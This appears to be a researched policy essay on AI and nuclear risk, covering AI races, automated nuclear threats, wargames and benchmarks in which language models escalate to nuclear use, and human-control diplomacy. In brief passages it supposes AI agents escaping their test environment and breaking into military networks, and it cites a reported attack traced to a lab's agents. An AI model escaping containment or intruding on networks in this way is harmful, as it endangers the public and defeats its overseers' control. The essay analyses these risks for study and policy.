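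It is doubtful that they could. In nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates after an attack that is hard to miss, but here it would have to act before its rival succeeded, based on progress it could barely see. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A state that feared being too late would have a reason to act early on weak evidence.

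Researchers also disagree about whether sabotage would work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that sabotage or a missile strike could stop work in a data centre almost immediately, and that states cannot currently prevent either. But stopping one data centre would not necessarily end a national programme, because copies of the AI could survive elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They cite, among others, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's reply to the proposal.

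Other objections apply to the whole idea of a decisive lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that dominance might require being many steps ahead, and that a rival could catch up by stealing the leading model. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power and still cannot make it do much against its will. The United States also had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union, but did not use that advantage to attack the Soviets.

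Nuclear risk could rise if AI improved faster than rivals could protect their weapons. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could undermine mutual assured destruction. Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that very rapid progress could leave nuclear forces temporarily vulnerable. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines better than most people realise, but never well enough for a disarming strike. Even if AI improved overnight, armed forces would need time to test it, change their plans and persuade a leader to rely on it.

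People in US politics already describe AI as a race. A US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" AGI programme in 2024, and President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence. A deliberate strike to stop a rival's AI project remains speculative.

An AI race could more plausibly lead to war over Taiwan. The island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so the race gives both the United States and China another reason to care who controls it. A crisis could start over Taiwan's political status, as people have long feared, and the chips could make it harder to settle.

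### How AI could make nuclear war less likely

Each of these paths has a counterpart that could reduce the risk. The tools that look for missiles could also help to verify arms control, as Rendall and colleagues briefly suggest. An inspector needs to know how many launchers a country has, perhaps twice a year, while an attacker needs to know where every launcher is now. A state could therefore agree to have its launchers counted but not tracked, though it would have to trust its rival to stop at counting. With New START expired, even an approximate count would be valuable. This use is plausible, but Rendall and colleagues give no example of a treaty that relies on AI.

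AI may also help militaries hide their forces more than it helps rivals find them. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that it could improve military deception so much that it acts as a "fog of war machine". Software could choose where to put decoys, or when to move launchers so that satellites would miss them. If he is right, AI would make second-strike forces safer, and their owners would have less reason to fire early. But better deception could also make innocent movements of forces harder to recognise.

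AI could help calm a crisis by making intelligence clearer, for instance by showing that trucks leaving a base were going to a routine exercise. Trinkunas and Lin also suggest that spying on an opponent's networks could help a government understand the opponent's intentions, though the opponent could panic if it discovered the intrusion. Some benefits may be slow to arrive. In his roundtable article, Horowitz writes that people often trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and only later learn what it can do. A warning tool could be dangerous in the first period, and officers might ignore it in the second even when it correctly identified a false alarm.

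Defending networks may be the most promising of these uses. A nuclear command's engineers can read its software and use AI to search it for flaws, while an attacker has to guess what it contains. If AI makes flaws easier to find, this access should help the defender, provided it repairs them. However, repairs to old military equipment can be slow, and Winter-Levy considers it an open question whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

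AI could also help officials prepare for crises. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes running hundreds of simulated crises to map how they might escalate, without claiming to predict what a real leader would do. Trinkunas and Lin point out that in a war, accurate conventional weapons can give leaders an alternative to nuclear use. AI that helped such weapons avoid nuclear sites would make that alternative safer.

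All of these benefits are plausible, and people are already working on several of them. But there is no public case of AI calming a nuclear crisis or leading to nuclear use.

### Which paths need political hostility?

| Path | Could it operate between friendly states? | Could it start a crisis by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking of nuclear forces | No | Unlikely, unless a state suddenly disperses its missiles |
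| Faster conventional war | No | No, because it needs a war or the expectation of one |
| False video and audio | Rarely | Possibly, if relations are already tense |
| Intrusion and mistaken blame | Yes, but it would seldom be dangerous | Yes, if the victim suspects a nuclear rival |
| Race for advanced AI | Only if the lead itself destroys trust | Yes, probably over months or years |

Britain's nuclear deterrent depends entirely on submarines, and the US Navy is very good at finding submarines. The British government does not put its forces on alert in response, because it does not expect an American attack, but the same sonar would be a threat in Russian hands. Tracking and faster warfare therefore add to the danger between states that already fear each other, and better relations would remove most of their effect.

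An intrusion into a military network can happen without any political decision. A criminal, or an AI agent that has escaped its test environment, could break in even when international tension is low. Politics would still affect the response. Friendly governments would probably call each other and look for the cause, while hostile ones might put forces on alert before doing so.

Of the ways AI could affect nuclear risk, the AI race is the most likely to increase hostility between countries. Two countries with manageable disputes could come to see each other as mortal threats because each believed the other was about to gain a permanent advantage. The race would then raise nuclear risk by increasing the tension between them. How much a country fears losing the race also depends on who is ahead. The United States would be very unlikely to sabotage a British data centre to stop a British AI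 project, but some people in Washington would want to sabotage an identical Chinese one.

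## What do experiments and simulated crises show?

Researchers can't repeat a real nuclear crisis with and without AI, so they study imaginary ones. They can tell some people that a computer controls a nuclear threat and others that a leader does, or have two language models play opposing heads of state. This lets them change one factor and observe its effect, but the participants don't face the consequences of a real crisis.

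### Would people give in to an automated nuclear threat?

A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed opponent is hard to believe, because carrying it out could be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the car has a good chance of winning, since only the other driver can avoid the crash. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether giving a computer control of a nuclear launch has a similar effect.

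They ran three experiments in Britain, with 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024. Everyone read a story in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces but did not mention nuclear weapons.

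Participants then read that he had threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO crossed that line. In one version of the threat, humans kept control of the launch. In the other, Russian AI would fire automatically as soon as warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft, and British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. Each member of the public read one version, while the MPs read both in random order.

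The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the non-automated one.

| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would fire if NATO crossed the line | 12 points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| Willingness to cross the line | Lower (20% strongly opposed, against 11%) | Lower, but not significant | 9 points lower |
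| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

Participants in the 2023 experiment read explicitly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from the later experiments because someone might be able to override a real system. With the milder wording, the public still found the automated threat more credible, but the effect on willingness to resist was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

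The MPs' answers are harder to explain. On average they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 percent whether or not the nuclear threat was automated, yet fewer of them would cross the line when it was. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when the opponent was an unfamiliar machine that nobody could negotiate with. Backing down might also have been easier to justify to voters if MPs could blame an unprecedented system. The experiment tested neither explanation.

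The gap may also be small or due to chance. Nine percentage points of 117 MPs is ten or eleven people. On the full seven-point scale of support, the gap was 0.18 points, and a gap that large would appear by chance about 4 percent of the time if automation had no effect. The comparison also covered several outcomes, which makes a positive result on one of them more likely to occur by chance.

The evidence that an explicit nuclear threat works better than a vague one is stronger, because the result held in all three samples. In 2023, the share of the public who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35 percent after the vague threat to 56 percent after an explicit one. Support for using missiles and aircraft fell from 54 to 45 percent. Automation may therefore make a threat more effective, but much of the effect comes from making the threat explicit.

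The experiments are good evidence of the direction in which a threat pushes opinion, but poor evidence of whether a British government would give in. An MP filling in a questionnaire has no intelligence briefing, cannot phone an ally, and will not be blamed for abandoning Estonia or for getting London destroyed. In a real crisis, the prime minister's view would also matter much more than a typical MP's.

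### Advice, drones and break-ins

Other experiments with people have tested automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

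If the same pattern holds in armed forces, both sides of the earlier disagreement about automation bias could be right about different people, and a short introductory course might make a warning officer more likely to accept a machine's mistake. But the participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task. They had not spent years watching a warning system perform well, which is the experience most likely to make an officer trust it.

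New technology can also make people less likely to escalate. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) compared how teams of national security professionals responded to the same crisis when an opponent shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Teams that lost a drone escalated less. This fits the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, when drones let both governments strike without risking pilots.

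People piloted these drones remotely, so the result is about removing the crew, not about AI. It also leaves out how often governments lose aircraft. If losing a drone led to retaliation half as often as losing a crewed aircraft, but governments sent drones into danger three times as often and lost them at the same rate, the number of retaliations would rise by half.

Wargames have also given players cyber access to an opponent's nuclear command. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a series of games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics from around the world. Many players who had this access used it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with access launched a nuclear attack. These results support the concern that cyber access is tempting to use in a crisis. They also show that people with relevant experience, and not only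 AI models, sometimes use nuclear weapons in a game.

### AI models as heads of state

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two invented nuclear superpowers. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

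The game worked like this:

1. Each model wrote an assessment of the crisis and of its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do, then chose an action, which could be different. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.
4. The game revealed both actions at once. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and the opponent was not told that this was an accident.

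The table shows how often each model reached each of four levels of escalation, as a share of the 14 times it played (a game against itself counts twice).

| Model | Nuclear alert or other signal | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
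| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne's 95 percent figure is easy to misquote because it describes two different results. Both sides made nuclear signals in 20 of the 21 games, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21. Neither result refers to all-out nuclear war. A model's action reached that level only three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because the accident rule caused it for GPT-5.2.

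GPT-5.2 seemed to play very differently when games had a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six appearances and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six of eight. Facing defeat as time ran out in one of these games, it ordered several tactical strikes that it called "strictly limited to military targets", but the accident rule turned them into all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted a conventional attack.

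However, the deadlines came with particular stories, such as the possible fall of a regime or fear of a first strike. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. To do so, he would need to run the same story with and without a deadline.

The rules of the game may explain much of the nuclear use. Territory shifted towards whichever side took the more escalatory action, and a side with a large enough lead won. The models could see the territorial score, and Claude referred in its written reasoning to being close to total victory. Under these rules, GPT-5.2's restraint in the games without deadlines was a losing strategy. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which Payne finds puzzling, but conceding would have done little to help it win. Real leaders also want territory and prestige, but they want to survive, and the game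 had no comparable penalty for nuclear war.

The opponent's responses may be more informative. The opponent reduced its own level of escalation only 25 percent of the time after a nuclear-level action, and 18 percent of the time after actual nuclear use. If an official used these models to predict an enemy's response to a nuclear threat, the usual prediction would be that the enemy would not back down. That might discourage the official from making the threat, or persuade him that only a larger one would work.

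Payne's study had no human players to compare with the models. Payne calls the models' rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but history is the wrong comparison for a game. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, was an early comparison of language models with people, using a simulated crisis between the United States and China. It found that the models could respond more aggressively than national security experts, and that changes in the scenario affected the models' answers. The game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether people would have used nuclear weapons less often than Payne's models did.

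### AI models as advisers

Officials are more likely to ask a language model for advice than to let it act as head of state. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to this advisory role. They told eight models to act as advisers and gave them 151 multiple-choice scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which country the model advised and added sentences to the story, producing 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to every model five times, shuffling the order of the answers.

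In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The last column shows how often a model gave the same answer all five times.

| Model | Recommended a nuclear threat | Recommended nuclear use | Same answer five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% |
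| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | Under 0.01% | 47% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% |

One scenario resembles the "use it or lose it" problem that Kroenig calls a false dilemma. In it, Chinese conventional strikes have destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal, and some people want to respond with a high-yield nuclear strike. In the answer that Jensen and colleagues reproduce, Gemini rejected a first strike but recommended threatening one. The models as a group also recommended nuclear threats far more often than nuclear use.

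The same model often gave different advice when asked the same question again. On 24 percent of the escalation prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. For DeepSeek the figure was 42 percent. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five when asked a question, two officers who each ask it once will get conflicting advice 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). Unless they compare answers, neither will know that the recommendation could have been different. Greater consistency did not always mean greater caution, since Gemini was both the most consistent model and the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

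The models also gave different advice to different countries. On average, they recommended a nuclear option in 31 percent of responses when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. For GLM, the figures were 55 and 13 percent. The difference may partly reflect real policy, as some states are more open about threatening early nuclear use. It may also reflect how the models' training text describes North Korea.

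This matters for using AI models of foreign leaders to predict their decisions, as Peters recommends for China. If a model exaggerates North Korea's willingness to make nuclear threats, an American planner who relies on it may prepare for a threat that North Korea would not otherwise have made. North Korea could then see those preparations and become more willing to make one. The benchmark cannot show whether the models exaggerate, because nobody knows the right answers.

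The wording of the prompts had a smaller effect. Telling the models that the nation's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It had no significant effect on the other five models. All the prompts were in English, but Jensen and colleagues cite a separate study in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when told to reason in Japanese.

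The benchmark is well suited to measuring how much a model's advice changes with the country, the wording or luck, but it is less useful for judging the level of risk. Experts did not answer the same questions, so we cannot tell whether recommending a nuclear threat 10 or 20 percent of the time is unusually aggressive. The set answers also left out options such as private negotiation. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts, models chose it 19 percent of the time. Finally, nobody acted on the advice. An official might ignore a recommendation to threaten nuclear war, or give more weight to a model's summary of the intelligence than to its recommendation.

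### Do newer models behave differently?

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its appearances in Payne's games but recommended their use in fewer than one in 10,000 of its benchmark answers. Because the model was the same in both studies, the difference must come largely from the way the researchers tested it. The two studies therefore don't show that models are becoming more restrained, even though Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its appearances in the games and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark.

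In a long game, a model has many chances to cross the nuclear threshold, and one crossing is enough to count. If a model had a 5 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, it would use them in about 54 percent of 15-turn games (1 − 0.95^15). The benchmark tests one decision at a time and, unlike the games, does not reward escalation.

Older and newer games are also hard to compare because their rules differ. Jensen and colleagues report that in a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, most models escalated in wargames between invented countries but rarely used nuclear weapons. The newer models Payne tested used them in nearly every game. To find out whether newer models are more dangerous, researchers would have to give old and new versions the same test.

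Some evidence suggests that differences between companies' models last. Payne sees striking parallels with an earlier tournament of simple cooperation games, in which OpenAI's models were the most trusting and Google's exploited cooperative opponents. But that tournament did not involve nuclear weapons, and GPT-5.2, which was usually restrained, played very differently under deadlines. Neither the nuclear games nor the benchmark tested the newer GPT-6 Astra, so their results may not apply to it.

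### Would a government want an automated threat?

Among these experiments, the best evidence of a second-order effect concerns the appeal of automated threats to leaders. AI gives leaders a new kind of threat, and the British results suggest that it might weaken resistance in the threatened country with little extra disadvantage to the leader who makes it. Explicit nuclear threats made the British public more afraid of Russia and more willing to increase military spending, but automating the threat did not significantly add to either effect.

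No state is known to have acted on this. Perimeter, the closest precedent, was for retaliation, not for seizing territory. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin's 2019 proposal for an American "automated strategic response system" based on AI, which Schwartz and Horowitz cite, was also for retaliation.

One likely reason is that the threat is very dangerous to the country making it. In the simple model of mistaken launch used earlier, serious false alarms occurred once every two years, so the chance of one during a month-long crisis would be about 4 percent. If people launched in response to one in 100 such alarms, the chance of a mistaken launch that month would be about 0.04 percent. A machine that fired on every serious alarm would raise it to about 4 percent. After a mistaken launch, Russia could face British, French and American retaliation for a war its leader had not chosen to start.

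The British MPs did not seem to see this danger. They put the chance of an accidental launch at 28 percent under the automated threat and 26 percent under the other, not a significant difference. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that policymakers may trust a government to test such a system before using it. That trust seems misplaced in a crisis, when a leader would have little time for testing and a strong reason to switch the system on anyway.

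An automated threat is also hard to prove. A government cannot see whether a rival's software has a hidden override, the way a driver in a game of chicken can see the other throw out the steering wheel. In the experiments, intelligence agencies removed this doubt by confirming that the system was on. A real opponent might suspect a bluff and do what the threat was meant to prevent. If the system was genuine, nobody could then stop it from carrying out the threat.

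Conversely, a leader could announce an automated system without building one. If his opponents believed him, he would get the advantage of the threat without the risk that the machine would launch by accident. AI would then have changed the outcome of a nuclear crisis even though it was not part of anyone's command system.

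## What can diplomacy do about AI and nuclear weapons?

Several governments have pledged that people will decide on any use of nuclear weapons. This pledge is the main result of diplomacy on AI and nuclear weapons so far, and a leader who let a computer control a nuclear threat would break it. Diplomats have worked to reduce nuclear risk since the 1960s, and the older agreements give better evidence of what works.

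### What worked in the Cold War

The most direct way for diplomacy to reduce the risk is to settle the dispute that might lead to war. Disputes over Berlin brought the Soviet Union and the West close to fighting in 1948 and 1961. In 1971 the four powers that occupied the city agreed on access to it, and there was never another crisis of that size over the city. In the simple model of mistaken launch used earlier, settlements like this reduce the share of time spent in crisis.

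Diplomacy can also limit forces. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 land-based missiles by 1991, with each side's inspectors watching. The treaty removed the American Pershing II, which Soviet leaders feared could hit their command posts within about ten minutes. The inspected destruction is strong evidence that the treaty changed the two countries' arsenals, but it doesn't show how much the treaty lowered the chance of war.

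Giving notice of launches and exercises prevents false alarms. Since 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) have had to tell each other at least 24 hours before test-firing a long-range missile. Nobody can count the false alarms this has prevented, but when Russia suspended the New START treaty in 2023, it said it would keep sending the notices, so it presumably found them useful. Notice only helps if it reaches the radar crews, and Norway's notice of a rocket launch in 1995 didn't reach Russia's.

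A crisis line lets a government explain its actions to a rival quickly. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American carrier aircraft were flying to the ship, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an attack.

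Rules of conduct reduce dangerous encounters. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other and sometimes collided. A 1972 agreement on incidents at sea required them to keep their distance and banned simulated attacks, and naval officers met every year to discuss violations. In 1985, when relations were poor, the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said there were far fewer incidents than in the 1960s and early 1970s. The agreement could not stop deliberate confrontations, such as in 1988, when Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

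Confidence-building measures, such as notices, hotlines and rules of conduct, make a rival's behaviour easier to understand without limiting its weapons. They are attractive for AI because it is very hard to limit.

### What the human-control pledges cover

The table compares the main pledges. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) trace most of them in the SIPRI study *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*.

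| Pledge | What people must control | Does it cover warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or end nuclear use | Yes, where the action is "critical" |
| British Defence AI Strategy, 2022 | Nuclear weapons, which stay under "human political control" at all times | Not explicitly |
| Joint paper by the United States, Britain and France, 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes, where the action is "critical" |
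| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |

France's pledge is mainly the joint paper. It has also insisted on a human chain of command in talks on autonomous weapons in general.

The American wording of 2022 is broader than the wording China accepted in 2024, because it requires a person to be "in the loop" for each critical step. In Blair's timeline, the warning teams report their confidence in an attack at minute 4, and STRATCOM's commander recommends a response at about minute 10. Under the 2024 wording, software could do both jobs, and could also send out the launch order once the president had made the decision.

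Su and colleagues point out that, even with the broader wording, governments have not said which actions count as critical or agreed on what the person must do. A warning officer who accepts a machine's 96 percent score without checking it still counts as being in the loop. Even the Soviet Perimeter system could arguably satisfy the 2024 wording, since its bunker crew had the final say.

AI is most likely to enter nuclear decision-making through the steps that the narrower pledge doesn't cover. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of STRATCOM, who said in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret large amounts of data, a use that doesn't break either pledge.

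Several nuclear states have promised less. In October 2025, Su and colleagues found no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons from Russia, India, Israel or North Korea. The commander of Russia's missile forces had said that replacing a person in the decision was "currently impractical", but this doesn't commit Russia to keeping a person in the decision as technology changes. Pakistan has endorsed a 2024 declaration on military AI that repeats the broader wording.

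Some countries without nuclear weapons dislike the pledge for a different reason. They fear that a promise to keep humans in control makes it look acceptable for humans to use nuclear weapons. According to Su and colleagues, this objection led the United States to drop a sentence on human control from its 2023 declaration on military AI as it sought other countries' support.

### Treaties and resolutions in 2026

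New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and let each inspect the other 18 times a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so the treaty had lost much of its value before it ended. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that there is no agreed successor involving China. The United States wants one, but China has resisted such talks for years, according to Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*.

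The treaty did not mention AI, but its end could make AI more important. Without official figures and inspections, each country has to rely more on its own satellites and analysts, and on the software that helps them sort images. If the software overcounted a rival's launchers, the country would have no official declaration to check the count against.

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution on AI in nuclear command. It calls on nuclear-armed states to keep command systems that include AI under human control until nuclear weapons are abolished, and to state this in their published policies. In the committee that first considered it, 115 countries voted in favour, 8 voted against, including the United States and Russia, and 44 abstained. The American vote seems inconsistent with the country's 2022 policy review, which had promised something similar, but a government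 can support a rule and still not want the General Assembly to tell it how to run its nuclear forces.

The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty held a review conference in New York in spring 2026. In working papers for the conference, groups of countries without nuclear weapons had warned that AI could cause errors, speed up escalation and complicate deterrence. Rules for AI are difficult to agree on there because the conference works by consensus, and because India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the treaty and North Korea says it has left. That September, the Arms Control Association wrote that there were still no agreed definitions or accountability mechanisms for human control.

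### The American and Chinese talks

The most active diplomacy on AI is between the United States and China. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a passage from each announcement. Neither passage mentions nuclear weapons, and the two are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China writes "AI".

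The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The dialogue was due to advance when Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week.

After that meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. He also said no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control", and nobody has defined a major operation. It did not appear in any written statement after the talks (VOA's *US, China leaders agree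 on human control of military SI*). China has not published its own version, so the agreement is known only from an American official's account of the conversation.

Even a written version would have little effect on the speed of war. The 2026 campaign against Iran would have complied with it because, according to the American commander, people made every final decision to shoot.

The incident channel could be more useful. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese military network, Washington could tell Beijing that the intrusion wasn't an attack. But Washington would first have to know where the agents came from. OpenAI needed about a week to link the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and a company in that position would also have to tell its government promptly. China would then have to believe the message, and would be more likely to if the channel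 had already carried accurate reports of minor incidents.

Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The text does not mention AI. Gulf News notes that it sets no deadline or format for the talks and does not commit the three countries to a new treaty. Xi also called for mechanisms to prevent and manage crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*.

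### Promises that nobody can check

Supporters of human-control pledges see them as an easy first step. A pledge gives officials a standard to cite when someone proposes to automate another part of nuclear command, and it gives diplomats a reason to meet again.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026), a former senior American arms control official, calls the Biden-Xi statement "low-hanging fruit", because leaders would be very reluctant to let a computer decide whether to use nuclear weapons anyway. Some experts quoted by Su and colleagues say such commitments offer "little more than an illusion of safety" without standards for judging whether states are keeping them.

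An example with invented figures illustrates Ford's point. Suppose a government is 90 percent sure its rival will keep people in control. A rival that meant to do so would sign a pledge 95 percent of the time, and one that didn't would still sign 80 percent of the time. The government's confidence would rise only to 91 percent if the rival signed, but would fall to 69 percent if it refused. A pledge that is easy to make is therefore more informative when a state refuses it, though the state may have other reasons for refusing, as the American vote at the UN suggests.

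Verification is the harder problem. Suppose a state breaks a missile treaty at 2 percent of its sites. Eighteen random inspections a year would have about a 30 percent chance of finding a violation in the first year (1 − 0.98^18) and an 84 percent chance over five years. Inspectors can work this way because missiles and silos are large and slow to move. But software has no fixed number of copies, and a state could install a different version once the inspectors had left, so more inspections would not solve the problem.

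Even an honest state has good reason to hide how it uses AI. If it showed a rival how its warning software recognises a missile, the rival might learn to fool the software. Other states may hide their use to keep an advantage. Su and colleagues report that some observers think this is why Russia calls talk of AI governance premature.

Some useful measures don't depend on verification. A state can make itself safer by testing its warning software properly, or by requiring an officer to check alarms against data the software hasn't processed, even if its rival does neither. In 1962 American officials publicly described the coded locks they were putting on nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would build its own. The United States benefited from its locks without needing to inspect Soviet ones. Su and colleagues suggest that work on such locks could be a model for cooperation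 on AI.

Verification matters much more when restraint weakens a country militarily. If the United States stopped using AI to track Chinese submarines and China secretly kept using it to track American ones, the United States would be worse off. Countries are unlikely to make such agreements without some way to check compliance.

### Three sets of proposals

Su and colleagues propose the widest range of measures. They want nuclear states to tell each other which features of AI systems they find destabilising, and to agree on standards for testing. They also propose rules for behaviour, since states are unlikely to give up whole technologies. These rules would be modelled on the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea and a 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities. They give two examples of activities the rules might cover. In December 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States tested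 the use of AI on sonar data to track Chinese submarines. In May 2024 a Chinese satellite thought to carry AI processors photographed an American naval base in Virginia.

The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons, wants a formal commitment to human control, ideally a binding one, and talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. It also wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack.

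Ford thinks AI advice could improve a president's decision. A president who wanted to spare certain targets now has only minutes and a limited list of prepared options, and AI might help him to change an option and estimate the casualties. Ford even sees some logic in autonomous nuclear attacks once an all-out war has begun, when the remaining aim is to destroy enemy weapons quickly. (He acknowledges that this would hardly be consistent with the Biden-Xi statement.)

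He worries more about conventional war between nuclear powers. Leaders in such a war have to win battles while avoiding nuclear escalation, and he doubts anyone knows how to train AI to do both. This suggests the most useful rules would cover conventional targeting.

Suppose that during a war over Taiwan, American software recommends bombing a Chinese communications bunker that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, and a commander approves. The commander has kept every human-control pledge in the table, but China may think an attack on its nuclear forces has begun. Unlike those pledges, rules of conduct could help, but only if the two countries had identified such sites as dangerous targets beforehand and still followed the rules in wartime.

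A firebreak might stop the software from passing on the target until a political leader approved it. The United States could build this without China's help. The firebreak would reassure China only if China knew it existed, but if China also knew which sites it protected, China could move more of its conventional command into them.

Ford seems right about where the larger danger lies. The association's proposal on prompt retaliation could have the largest effect on false alarms, because it would give leaders more time whether the fault came from AI or from a radar. It would also be hard to achieve, since the United States and Russia would have to change plans they have kept for decades. The measures that Su and colleagues propose on testing and shared definitions would do less but look much more achievable. The forecasters discussed earlier put crisis communications first, ahead of a moratorium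 on risky AI.

### Do agreements cause calm or follow it?

The Shenzhen declaration repeats a sentence about nuclear war that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted in 1985, two years before they signed the treaty on land-based missiles. Five nuclear powers, including Russia, repeated it in January 2022. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and Putin began making nuclear threats. The wording was the same both times, so it cannot explain why the outcomes differed. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, also points out that the Shenzhen text names no current war, whereas Reagan and Gorbachev's 1987 summit statement at least named Afghanistan.

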